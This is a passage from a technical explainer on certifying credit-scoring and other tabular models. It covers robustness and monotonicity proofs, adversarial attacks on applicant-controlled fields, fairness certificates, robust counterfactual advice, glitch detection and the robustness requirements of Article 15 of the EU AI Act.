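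A payment holiday can make a model that approves everyone look as accurate as one that identifies every borrower who cannot pay. Suppose 10% of borrowers cannot pay, but half of them are recorded as up to date because their payments are on hold. The measured accuracy of the model that approves everyone rises from 90% to 95%. The other model's falls from 100% to 95%, because half of its correct refusals are counted as errors.

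Changes in how outcomes are recorded can also look like label shift. A uniform correction like the one Shoeibi and colleagues applied to LendingClub's loans could be needed because borrowers became riskier or because the lender began counting more late payments as defaults. Certified accuracy also depends on the recorded labels.

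## What is certified in credit-scoring models?

A lender that asks for a robust credit model may mean any of three properties. Stability means small errors in an application don't change the decision. Resistance to manipulation means applicants can't win approval by altering the fields they control. Monotonicity means the score never moves in the wrong direction when a given feature rises.

| Property | Rows it covers | Usual evidence for credit models |
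|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rows close to one applicant's row | A proof for some types of model, failed attacks for others |
| Resistance to manipulation | Rows the applicant could submit instead | Failed attacks |
| Monotonicity | Normally every possible row | A design that guarantees it, or a proof after training |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A monotone score, for example, can still jump at a threshold. Monotonicity doesn't prevent manipulation either, because when a higher income can only help an application, applicants can benefit from overstating their income.

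To prove that a model resists manipulation, a verifier could vary only the fields that applicants control. The limits on that variation are hard to choose because a dishonest applicant may make large changes.

### Monotone by design

The small network discussed earlier computes the score $h_1-0.25\,h_2$, where $h_1=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, $h_2=\text{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt. Its approval of an applicant at (0.6, 0.2) is stable for errors of up to 0.1 in each feature, but its score is not monotone in income. When debt exceeds income, $h_1$ is zero and the score is $-0.25(x_1+x_2)$, which falls as income rises. With a debt of 0.6, an applicant with an income of 0.2 scores −0.2, and one with an income of 0.3 scores −0.225.

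The lender declines both applicants, so the fault changes no decision here. But if the lender used the score to rank declined applicants for a smaller loan, the applicant with the higher income would rank second.

One way to rule this out is to allow only non-negative weights, after reversing the sign of features such as debt. Liu, Han and colleagues point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that a ReLU network with such weights is always convex. Each extra dollar of income must then raise the score by at least as much as the one before, so the model can't represent a benefit that levels off.

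A less restrictive design limits how steep the network can be and then adds a straight line. In the example, the score never falls by more than 0.25 per unit of income. Adding $0.25\,x_1$ therefore makes the score monotone, with a slope of 1 where income exceeds debt and 0 where it doesn't. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, note that engineers have to choose the steepness limit in advance, and that this limit can severely restrict the weights of a deep network.

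The guarantee is easier to get for tree ensembles. A boosted ensemble is monotone if each of its trees is monotone, and libraries such as XGBoost can enforce this during training.

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) describes a network designed for credit scoring. The model sums the outputs of one small network per feature, so a lender can plot each feature's effect as a curve. To make the score monotone in a feature, training only has to give that feature's curve a slope of the right sign everywhere.

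Chen and Ye also add a rule for pairs of features. Suppose one feature counts payments less than six months late and another counts payments more than six months late. If the two counts are equal, adding a payment to the second count must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding one to the first. They apply the rule only when the counts are equal because other comparisons have no obvious answer. For example, five recent credit inquiries and no older ones may be better or worse than two recent and three older ones.

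On two public credit datasets, standard machine-learning methods repeatedly broke both rules. Chen and Ye's monotone models were as accurate as unrestricted networks, but their training procedure checks the slopes only at evenly spaced points and assumes the curves are smooth in between, so passing the check does not quite prove that a model follows the rules.

Polo-Molina and colleagues show how slopes checked at separate points can prove that a whole curve rises. If the slope at a point is $g > 0$, and the slope can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, then it stays positive within a distance of $g/L$. On a grid with points 0.01 apart, every value is within 0.005 of a grid point. With $L=2$, a slope above 0.01 at every grid point therefore proves that the whole curve rises.

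Their algorithm, LipVor, extends this to models with several inputs and to activation functions other than ReLU. It divides the input space into cells, one around each tested point, and certifies the model if every cell lies within its point's safe distance. The number of cells can grow very quickly with the number of features. For example, halving the range of each of 20 features creates about a million cells. In an additive model each curve has a single input, so a few hundred points per feature may be enough.

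### Monotonicity proved after training

Liu and colleagues start from an ordinary ReLU network and repeat three steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, measured at 1,024 random points that change at every training step.
2. Search for the lowest slope anywhere in the input space.
3. If it is negative, increase the penalty and train again.

An exact search is possible because the slope of a ReLU network depends only on which hidden units are on. In the example, the slope in income is $z_1-0.25\,z_2$, where each $z$ is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. A mixed-integer solver searches the on-off combinations that some applicant can produce for the one with the lowest slope. Here it would find $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, with a slope of −0.25, and the check would fail. The solver doesn't always need to find the exact minimum, since any lower bound of at least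 zero proves that the slope is never negative.

For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check the layers two at a time. If every pair of layers is monotone, so is the whole network. But a network can be monotone even when one of its pairs isn't, so this method rejects some monotone networks unless training makes every pair monotone.

Plotting the score against one feature at a time can miss monotonicity violations, so it can't safely replace these checks. In a network for predicting reoffending, Liu and colleagues found a person for whom all four plots looked monotone, but a violation appeared only when several features changed together.

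### What the 2026 result says about cost

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, compares how hard it is to prove monotonicity and robustness. For ReLU networks, both problems are co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample, but no known algorithm can quickly prove in every case that none exists. (The NP-completeness of robustness verification refers to the search for that counterexample.)

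The proof turns a logical puzzle into a question about monotonicity. Given a formula with many yes-or-no variables, Wurm builds a ReLU network $g(z)$ whose output lies between 0 and 1. If no assignment of the variables makes the formula true, the output is always 0. If some assignment does, the output reaches 1 somewhere. He then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and defines a new score,

$$s(z,t)=\text{relu}\big(g(z)-t\big).$$

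If $g$ is always 0, then $s$ is always 0 too and never falls as $t$ rises. If $g(z)=1$ for some $z$, then at that $z$, $s$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. So a program that could always decide monotonicity quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

Wurm acknowledges that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already settled the ReLU case. He adds the explicit construction and extends the result to other activation functions. With the usual sigmoid units, the problem is at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

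The result means that a lender can use a robustness solver to check monotonicity, once someone has written a program that gives the solver two copies of the network whose inputs differ in one feature. The two checks may still take different amounts of time on the same model. In the small example, both hidden units stay on within 0.09 of the applicant at (0.6, 0.2), so a robustness check there involves only one case. A monotonicity check involves more cases because it covers all applicants, including those for whom the first unit is off. Liu and colleagues regard monotonicity as the harder problem for this reason.

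A robustness proof limits how far a score can move near one applicant, whereas a monotonicity proof fixes only the direction the score moves when a given input increases, and does so for every applicant. A monotonicity proof over the whole input space therefore still holds after the mix of applicants changes, but it doesn't predict how many of them will default.

Chen and Ye give a reason why monotone models might be more accurate on new data. In the data they describe, default doesn't always become more common as late payments increase, perhaps because lenders sell bad accounts to collection agencies or because people with bad records rarely get credit. A standard model can learn this misleading pattern and rate an obviously risky customer as safe. But Chen and Ye say they did not find this benefit in their own experiments. In Tan's mortgage study, monotone features alone did not reliably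 improve the ranking of crisis loans.

### Attacks on fields that applicants control

The evidence on manipulation comes from attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used almost 400,000 LendingClub loans to train a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that weighs features against one another). Their attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and zip code.

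They compared two gradient attacks, which use the model's sensitivities to choose a change within a limit, with an attack that seeks the smallest change that flips a decision, and with random corruption of the fields. For each attack, they also trained models on data in which 20% of the rows were altered. The table gives the transformer's AUROC and includes only one of the gradient attacks because the two gave almost identical results.

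| Training | Ordinary data | Gradient attack | Smallest-change attack | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Against the gradient attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Against the smallest-change attack | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Against random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Against a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

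Training against the gradient attack also helped against the smallest-change attack, but not against random corruption. Training against random corruption didn't help against either attack. The mixture gave the most balanced results. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same pattern on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, although the models ranked those borrowers less well.

The figure of 0.980 is suspicious, because a model shouldn't rank borrowers better when some of them have falsified their data. The gradient attack aimed to make defaulters look like good borrowers, and it left a recognisable pattern in their rows. The model trained against it caught 68.4% of defaulters on ordinary data and 94.4% after the attack, so it had learned to treat the alteration as a sign of default. A stable model would have made the same decisions on both versions of the data. Niewzwaag and colleagues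 acknowledge that the model partly learned to recognise the fixed change, and consider the gains against the smallest-change attack more genuine.

Adversarial training also appeared to improve ordinary accuracy, from 82.4% to 84.6%. But the adversarially trained model approved more applicants and caught a smaller share of defaulters, 68.4% instead of 75.9%. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan might prefer the less accurate model.

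The study's absolute numbers are hard to apply to a real lender for two reasons. First, the gradient attacks could change each field by 0.1 after min-max scaling, which for income can mean $20,000 or more. Second, the ordinary AUROC of about 0.90 is far above the 0.71 that other researchers report for LendingClub loans. One of the inputs may reveal the outcome, although Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the issue date to prevent this.

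### Stronger attacks and foundation models

TabularBench, a benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, includes the LendingClub dataset LCLD. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) reused TabularBench's models and added two foundation models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model has already learned from large numbers of artificial tables. Instead of training it on loans, the user gives it up to 10,000 past loans with their outcomes as context for predicting new ones.

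The attack combined gradient steps with a slower search and preserved the known relations between columns. The table shows the share of defaulting loans that each model identified. In the hardened versions, the TabularBench networks were trained adversarially and the foundation models were given altered loans in their context.

| Model | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
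|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 2.8% | 65.1% | 10.2% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | not given | not given |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 60.4% | 41.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 60.3% | 39.6% |

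Most of the standard models failed almost completely, including XGBoost, the type of model that lenders are most likely to use. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much harder to fool, but after it TabNet recognised no defaulters, even without an attack. This table would not expose a model that declined everyone, because that model would score 100% in every column.

For the foundation models, replacing loans in the context with altered versions, while keeping their true outcomes, worked better than retraining. Fine-tuning TabPFN's weights on altered loans raised its score under attack from 9.0% to only 12.0%. When Djilani and colleagues instead altered the context using gradient steps alone, TabPFN recognised 42.0% of defaulters under a gradient attack but only 14.7% under the full attack. A lender that tested only the gradient attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

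Keeping the model secret is not a reliable defence either. Loans altered to fool VIME reduced XGBoost's score to 10.2%, about as low as a direct attack on XGBoost did. Djilani and colleagues ran an extra experiment on HELOC, FICO's home-equity data, but their main comparisons use LCLD and data on phishing links and intensive-care patients.

Neither study shows how robustness to attacks relates to accuracy after a shift. Both split the LendingClub loans at random, so the training and test loans come from the same years. Niewzwaag and colleagues list distribution shift among the questions for future research.

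### Flagging decisions that an error would reverse

A certificate could help a lender decide which applications to check before it pays out. Suppose an applicant reports a monthly income of $5,000, monthly debt payments of $1,900 (a debt-to-income ratio of 38%) and card utilisation of 16%. Under the score used earlier (100 minus the ratio minus half the utilisation, with approval at 50 or above), the applicant scores 54.

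Based on audits of past applications, the lender expects true income to be at most 10% below the stated figure and true utilisation to be at most 5 percentage points above the recorded figure.

| Possible error | Ratio | Utilisation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 16% | 54.0 | approve |
| Utilisation 5 points higher | 38.0% | 21% | 51.5 | approve |
| Income of $4,500 | 42.2% | 16% | 49.8 | decline |
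| Both | 42.2% | 21% | 47.3 | decline |

The approval has no certificate, so the system flags it. An error in utilisation alone can't reverse the decision, but an error in income can, so the lender asks for a pay slip. If it shows an income of $4,900, the ratio is 38.8% and the score is 53.2. The score would still be 50.7 if utilisation were 5 points higher, so the approval now has a certificate and needs no further checks.

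A sound verifier would do the same calculation for a more complex model. If its bounds are loose, it also flags some stable decisions, which wastes the reviewers' time. But it flags every decision that an error within the limits could reverse, whereas an attack can miss some.

A flag doesn't mean the applicant is likely to default. The limits can also go out of date. If applicants exaggerate their incomes more in a recession, the lender needs a new audit before it can rely on the flags.

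### Does certification scale to credit data?

Some researchers doubt that certificates are practical for lenders. Baviskar (2025), an independent researcher, writes in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many features and mixed constraints. This claim comes from a review of earlier work, and the paper's own experiments test attacks rather than verifiers. In one experiment on credit data, small changes lowered a neural network's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658. The concern about scaling is still reasonable, because exact solvers do time out on large tree ensembles and some relations between columns are non-linear.

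Lenders can choose models that are easy to certify. If a score is monotone in every numerical feature that may contain an error, its lowest value in a box of possible errors is at the corner where each feature takes its least favourable value, so the verifier only has to run the model once, at that corner. This works for neural networks and for boosted trees with any number of trees. If the features depend on one another, the corner may combine values that cannot occur together, but the score there is still a valid lower bound.

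Categorical features add little computation if only one or two of them may be wrong. For each possible combination of categories, the verifier can run the model at the worst corner of the numeric ranges, which covers errors in numbers and categories at the same time.

Not every feature has a natural direction. For example, a lender may not want to require the score to always rise or always fall with the number of open accounts. An additive model does not need such a requirement, because the verifier can find the lowest contribution of each feature separately and add them up. Credit models can also be small. Chen and Ye found that one hidden layer with two units was enough on their two datasets, even for an unrestricted network.

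The objection is stronger for foundation models. A large transformer computes each prediction from thousands of context loans, so neither shortcut applies. A lender that chose such a model for its accuracy would probably have to test its robustness with attacks.

### Research and actual use

The credit experiments described here use public datasets from LendingClub, Prosper, FICO and similar sources. They don't show a named lender, vendor or auditor using formal robustness certificates for live decisions, so it is unclear whether any do. Lenders may use certificates privately, and Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, note that companies closely guard their scoring systems, which makes them difficult to study from outside.

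Mwesigwa and colleagues also mention that Fair Isaac, which produces FICO scores, has claimed to prefer simpler regression models because they are easier to explain and perform about as well as complex ones. Such models would be easy to certify, but that doesn't show that anyone certifies them.

A nine-month study of digital lending in Nairobi looked at a market where lenders use data such as mobile-money records. Some borrowers there change SIM cards to manage their debts. If a score depends on the phone number's history, a new card can change much of an applicant's data at once, and a certificate for small errors in each field would not cover that change.

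## How are certificates used in other high-stakes decisions?

Hospitals, courts and public agencies also make decisions from tabular data. For these decisions, researchers have adapted certificates to check whether a model treats similar people alike and whether advice on how to get a better decision still works after the model is updated. In the benchmark studies described here, researchers trained or tested models on public data. None of the studies documents a certificate in use for live decisions.

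### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar people similar scores. Two people count as similar if they differ only slightly, apart from a protected attribute such as gender or race. A certificate of individual fairness is therefore a robustness certificate whose perturbation set allows any change to the protected attribute and small changes to the other features.

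Wicker, Piratia and Weller, in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023), certify for a person $x$ that

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\delta.$$

Here $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance with a matrix $S$. Features that shouldn't affect the score get large entries in $S$, so changing them adds little distance. Wicker and colleagues prove that everyone similar to $x$ lies in a box that extends $\delta\sqrt{S_{ii}}$ to either side of $x$ in each feature $i$. With $\delta=0.1$ and gender coded as 0 or 1, the entry for gender must be at least 100 for the box to contain both values. Interval bound propagation then bounds how much the score can change within the box.

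If features are strongly correlated in $S$, the box can be much larger than the set of similar people, so the certificate is sound but may be loose.

The decision is safe only if the score is more than $\varepsilon$ from the cut-off, as with Lipschitz margins. A model that gives everyone the same score is perfectly fair by this definition.

Earlier methods tried to certify fair treatment for every possible input, including people who don't exist, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. According to Wicker and colleagues, training a network with only 32 hidden units this way could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

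### Fairness in every nearby population

A certificate for one person doesn't cover the people a model will meet later. Wicker and colleagues therefore limit the average violation in every population $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance $\gamma$ of the sample:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\varepsilon(x)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the largest difference in score between $x$ and anyone similar. The formula contains no outcomes, so the guarantee holds even under concept shift. For the same reason, it implies nothing about accuracy.

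To compute the limit, the method gives each person in the sample an extra radius, averaging at most $\gamma$, and widens that person's box to match. It then searches for the allocation of extra radius that produces the highest average violation.

The result is sound only if this search finds the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that it does, because each person's bound can only rise as their radius grows. But a search can still get stuck at a local maximum when every bound has this property. Suppose two people share an extra radius of 0.2, and a share of $\varphi$ produces a violation of $\varphi$ for the first person and $12.5\varphi^2$ for the second. Giving the first person all the extra radius produces a total violation of 0.2. Moving a little of it to the second person lowers the total, so a gradual search could stop at 0.2, even though giving the second person all of it would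 produce 0.5.

A safer calculation charges a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of radius. For any such price,

$$\lambda\gamma+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\varphi}\big[\varepsilon_i(\varphi)-\lambda\varphi\big]$$

is a valid limit, and each maximum involves only one unknown. In the example, a price of 2.5 gives the correct total of 0.5.

The experiments used US census data with gender as the protected attribute. The table shows results for predicting health insurance with a two-layer network with 256 units per layer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the observed shifts are changes in state or year.

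| Training | Accuracy | Average violation, test sample | Highest average, observed shifts | Computed limit for nearby populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gender column removed | 72.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Against attacks (SenSR) | 70.9% | 0.538 | 0.865 | 0.899 |
| Certified for individuals | 69.9% | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| Certified for populations | 68.1% | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

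All the violations are upper bounds, so a value of 1.000 means that the verifier could prove nothing, not that the network is unfair. For SenSR, the average of the individual certificates rose from 0.538 to 0.865 under an observed shift, which shows that such an average can look much better on the original sample than elsewhere. The strictest training reduced the computed bound to 0.071 but lowered accuracy by four points. On the income data, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. These accuracies come from the ordinary test set, so they don't show which network would be most accurate in another state.

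To test geographic shift, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from Californians and chose the radius from measured distances between states, using 0.15 for the employment data and 0.4 for health insurance. A lower bound, found by searching for bad cases, closely followed the worst violation seen in other states. The upper bound was looser, and in a small network the gap between the two bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

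### Groups with equal outcome rates

Group fairness compares whole groups instead of similar individuals. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on a model's average loss on any nearby population in which every group has the same frequency of each outcome. It measures how near a population is with the Hellinger distance, not the Wasserstein distance.

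In the simpler version, only the sizes of the subgroups change, and the people within each one stay the same. Let $p_{sy}$ be the old share of people in group $s$ with outcome $y$, and $E_{sy}$ the model's error rate among them. In a population with equal outcome rates, each share is a product $k_s r_y$ of a group's size and an outcome's frequency. The certificate is the solution of

$$\max_{k,r}\sum_{s,y}k_s r_y E_{sy}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{sy}k_s r_y}\ \ge\ 1-\rho^2,$$

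where $\rho$ is the permitted distance. Kang and colleagues prove that this problem is convex, so a solver can find the exact maximum. Take a lender with two groups of borrowers:

| Subgroup | Old share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 54% | 5% |
| Group A, defaults | 6% | 50% |
| Group B, repays | 30% | 20% |
| Group B, defaults | 10% | 40% |

The old error rate is 15.7%, and the default rate is 10% in group A and 25% in group B. The nearest population with equal default rates is at a distance of 0.07, so no certificate exists below that. At a distance of 0.2, the error rate is at most 24.7%, which it reaches in a population where both groups default 38% of the time. Weber and colleagues' more general bound, which allows any change within the same distance, is 41%.

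This bound concerns accuracy on a new population, but it uses the old error rates and no local robustness certificates. Its link to fairness is also indirect. If the error rate in every subgroup is at most $\varepsilon$, the groups' approval rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the new population. In the example, this guarantees only that the difference is at most 50 points, while the actual difference in the worst population is 13 points.

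Kang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending, health and law school. They compared each bound with the model's loss on 30,000 randomly generated populations with equal outcome rates. The bound was usually tight when only the subgroup sizes changed, and looser when the people within each subgroup could change too.

### The unfair share of the input space

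For tree ensembles, a verifier can find every input that violates individual fairness, because the trees cut the input space into finitely many boxes. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses an SMT solver to list pairs of boxes that have different decisions and are close enough to contain similar people. Adding up the boxes' volumes gives the share of the input space in violation. If the user stops the program early, it still returns valid lower and upper limits on that share.

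They tested XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3. In the table, only the protected attribute may change.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Share of input space in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% |
| German credit | gender | 2.19% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | gender | 1.46% |
| Adult (income) | age | 0.36% |
| German credit | age | 0.04% |
| Adult (income) | gender | 0% |
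| LSAC (law students) | gender | 0% |

Like XCount's estimates of sensitive regions, these figures describe the input space, not people. But the method also shows where the violations are, so a bank could count how many of its current customers fall in those regions, then do the same for new customers without waiting for outcomes.

Even a tiny share can contain many violating inputs. For age in the German credit data, Zhao and colleagues drew almost a million in 32 seconds, while the best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour. The COMPAS data comes from a risk tool that US courts have used, but the 1.46% describes the researchers' own model, not the courts' tool.

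A result of 0% doesn't rule out discrimination through other columns that correlate with gender. Allowing those columns to change slightly can create violations that gender didn't cause. Suppose a model ignores gender and approves scores of 50 or more. A man with a score of 50.1 and a woman with 49.9 would count as a violation, although the small difference in their finances explains the different decisions. Every cut-off on a continuous feature produces such pairs. Zhao and colleagues can exclude most of them by considering only people for whom the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 70%.

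### Advice that survives an update

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what to change to get a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan with a salary $5,000 higher". The person may need months to follow the advice, and by then the lender may have updated its model. A certificate for such advice fixes the row and varies the model. It proves that the new row $x'$ gets the promised decision from every model whose parameters $\theta'$ are close to the current $\theta$:

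$$F_{\theta'}(x')=\text{approve}\quad\text{for every }\theta'\text{ with }\|\theta'-\theta\|_\infty\le\delta.$$

Suppose a lender computes income minus debt minus 0.5, in units of $100,000, and approves positive scores. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000 would need to earn more than $70,000 to be approved. If the two weights and the constant may each change by up to 0.05, the score can fall by $0.05\times(\text{income}+\text{debt}+1)$. A certificate that guarantees approval under any of these changes would require an income above $80,000, which doubles the minimum raise from $10,000 to $20,000.

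In *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a classifier and an advice generator together. Their method, VeriTraCER, minimises a bound on the worst result over nearby models, which it computes using interval methods with ranges for the weights. It ignores nearby models that would reverse the original decision about the person, since someone the new model approves needs no advice.

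The method certified 70% of the advice on FICO's home-equity data, 81% on Taiwanese credit-card data and 97% on data about online students. CounterNet, the uncertified method it builds on, reached 26%, 0% and 0%.

Meyer and colleagues then tested the advice outside the certified range by fine-tuning networks on two datasets with a real shift, one of fetal heart recordings and one of national life-expectancy figures.

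| Method | Advice still valid, fetal heart data | Size of change | Advice still valid, life expectancy | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTraCER | 98.7% | 0.250 | 99.5% | 0.216 |
| CounterNet | 98.1% | 0.220 | 96.7% | 0.164 |
| ROAR | 57.0% | 0.189 | 88.4% | 0.031 |
| SNS | 40.7% | 0.038 | 84.6% | 0.031 |

VeriTraCER's advantage over ROAR and SNS, two other methods for robust advice, seems to come mostly from training the classifier and the generator together, since CounterNet also does this and gets almost the same results. VeriTraCER's small lead over CounterNet also required changes that were 14% and 32% larger.

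Advice without a certificate can survive an ordinary model update. On the Taiwanese data, none of SNS's advice had a certificate, yet 98% of it survived retraining with a different random seed, compared with 88% for VeriTraCER. However, SNS mishandles categorical features, so some of its advice may describe impossible rows.

### Updates that the certificates don't cover

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six methods for robust advice on two medical datasets, a wine dataset and FICO's home-equity data. They tested the same advice against eight kinds of model change, including new random seeds, resampled data, different architectures and small random changes to the parameters. For each of five original small neural networks, they used 25 changed models of each kind.

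Two of the methods provide certificates. APΔS samples nearby models and gives a probabilistic guarantee, while RNCE uses intervals to cover all of them. Between 94.1% and 100% of APΔS's advice remained valid under small parameter changes, the kind its guarantee covers. The next table gives the average share that remained valid across all eight kinds of change, with the size of the recommended change in brackets. It also includes RobX, which has no certificate, and a baseline that selects a nearby training example.

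| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | Home equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| Nearby training example | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RobX (balanced setting) | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |

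On the breast-cancer data, only 11% of APΔS's advice remained valid after retraining with a new random seed. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only small parameter changes. Such changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.57% for new seeds.

The certified radius may explain part of the difference between datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba set it by measuring how far small updates moved the parameters, and got about 0.0075 for breast cancer and nearly 0.05 for home equity. When they instead measured the distance between independently trained networks, the breast cancer radius rose above 0.6, and APΔS found no advice in a small trial.

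Distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. In the two-unit loan network used earlier, swapping the hidden units changes one weight by 2 but leaves every prediction the same. A certificate with a radius of 2 would have to cover the swapped network along with many networks that decide at random.

RNCE's advice mostly remained valid after retraining, even though its certified radius was only 0.005. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their retraining procedures rather than to the certificate, and warn that another procedure could invalidate much of the same advice. On the breast cancer dataset, a baseline that chose a nearby training example worked almost as well as RNCE, which supports their caution. On the other datasets, RNCE's advice remained valid 12 to 17 percentage points more often than the baseline's, but it required changes 10% to 19% larger.

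RobX was the most reliable method, and it uses a form of local robustness. It adds noise to the recommended row and accepts the row only if the model's score stays high and steady. In these tests, stability under small input changes accompanied stability under retraining, though without any proof. But RobX also starts from training examples and often recommends large changes, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the stability check contributed.

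In all these tests, advice "survives" if the new model still gives the favourable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Kostrzewa and Zięba also trained their changed models on data from the same population as the originals, so their results don't cover a recession or a new group of patients.

### Decisions that flip and flip back

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for glitches, in which a model's score jumps up and back down, or down and back up, as one feature rises slightly. This pattern is more suspicious than instability alone, which isn't a fault because every useful model has a boundary where small changes flip the decision.

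In the pair of trees used earlier to explain verification, the score is 1 for debt-to-income ratios up to 25%, 6 between 25% and 35%, and 1 again above that. With a cut-off of 5, the lender would approve an applicant at 30% but decline one at 20%, even though the second applicant has less debt relative to income. The approval at 30% has a certificate for errors of up to 4 percentage points, but the certificate does not reveal this problem.

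For three points $x^-<x<x^+$ along one feature, the size of a glitch is

$$\frac{\min\{|s(x)-s(x^-)|,\ |s(x)-s(x^+)|\}}{x^+-x^-}.$$

In the example, it is close to 0.5 per percentage point. A model with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't have a glitch larger than $L/2$, because the middle point is always within half the total distance of one of the outer two. A monotone model has no glitches, however steep it is.

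Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete. Their tool, VIKRITI, uses a MILP solver and handled most of the models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees, in about an hour and a half.

In one public benchmark model, a robustness verifier found unstable decisions around 258 of 2,200 test cases. For 35 of those cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so some instability was to be expected. VIKRITI found 34 glitches around the sampled cases, a much shorter list for a reviewer to check. The comparison doesn't show whether the model is wrong more often near a glitch.

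The medical example is an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant from measurements of its cells. One measurement is the average number of concave points in the cell outlines, and higher values usually indicate a greater risk of cancer. With the other features fixed at certain values, the predicted risk dropped sharply as this number rose, then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues had trained the model on a public dataset, and it was not in clinical use, so the case only shows what a search could find before a hospital adopts such a model.

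They suspect that most glitches arise where training data was scarce, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a shift that brings in more patients of a rare type would also put more patients in the regions where the model's decisions flip back and forth.

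## What evidence of robustness do regulators and model validators ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires robustness in general terms, and a certificate of local robustness could be part of the evidence. Neither the Act nor US guidance on model risk requires a lender to prove that its decisions are locally robust. US bank supervisors put more weight on comparing a model's predictions with what later happened to the borrowers.

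### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Those on accuracy and robustness are in Article 15, and the European Commission's *Article 15* gives the legal text. Four of them matter most for a credit model:

- The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (paragraph 1).
- The instructions for use must declare its accuracy and the metrics behind the figures (paragraph 3).
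- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies (paragraph 4).
- It must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs, where appropriate with measures against adversarial examples (paragraph 5).

The article doesn't give a number for an appropriate level of robustness or mention formal proofs. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission must encourage others to develop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

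Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both meanings of robustness. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, which a certificate can address. The requirement that a system perform consistently is closer to accuracy under distribution shift, since a credit model may stay in use through a boom and a recession.

It is less clear whether dishonest applicants count as unauthorised third parties. Someone who overstates their income manipulates an input, but the lender could argue that they don't count because it asked them to fill in the form.

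Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. A credit model that learns only from the loans it approves has such a loop, and certificates don't help with it.

### Which credit models the Act covers

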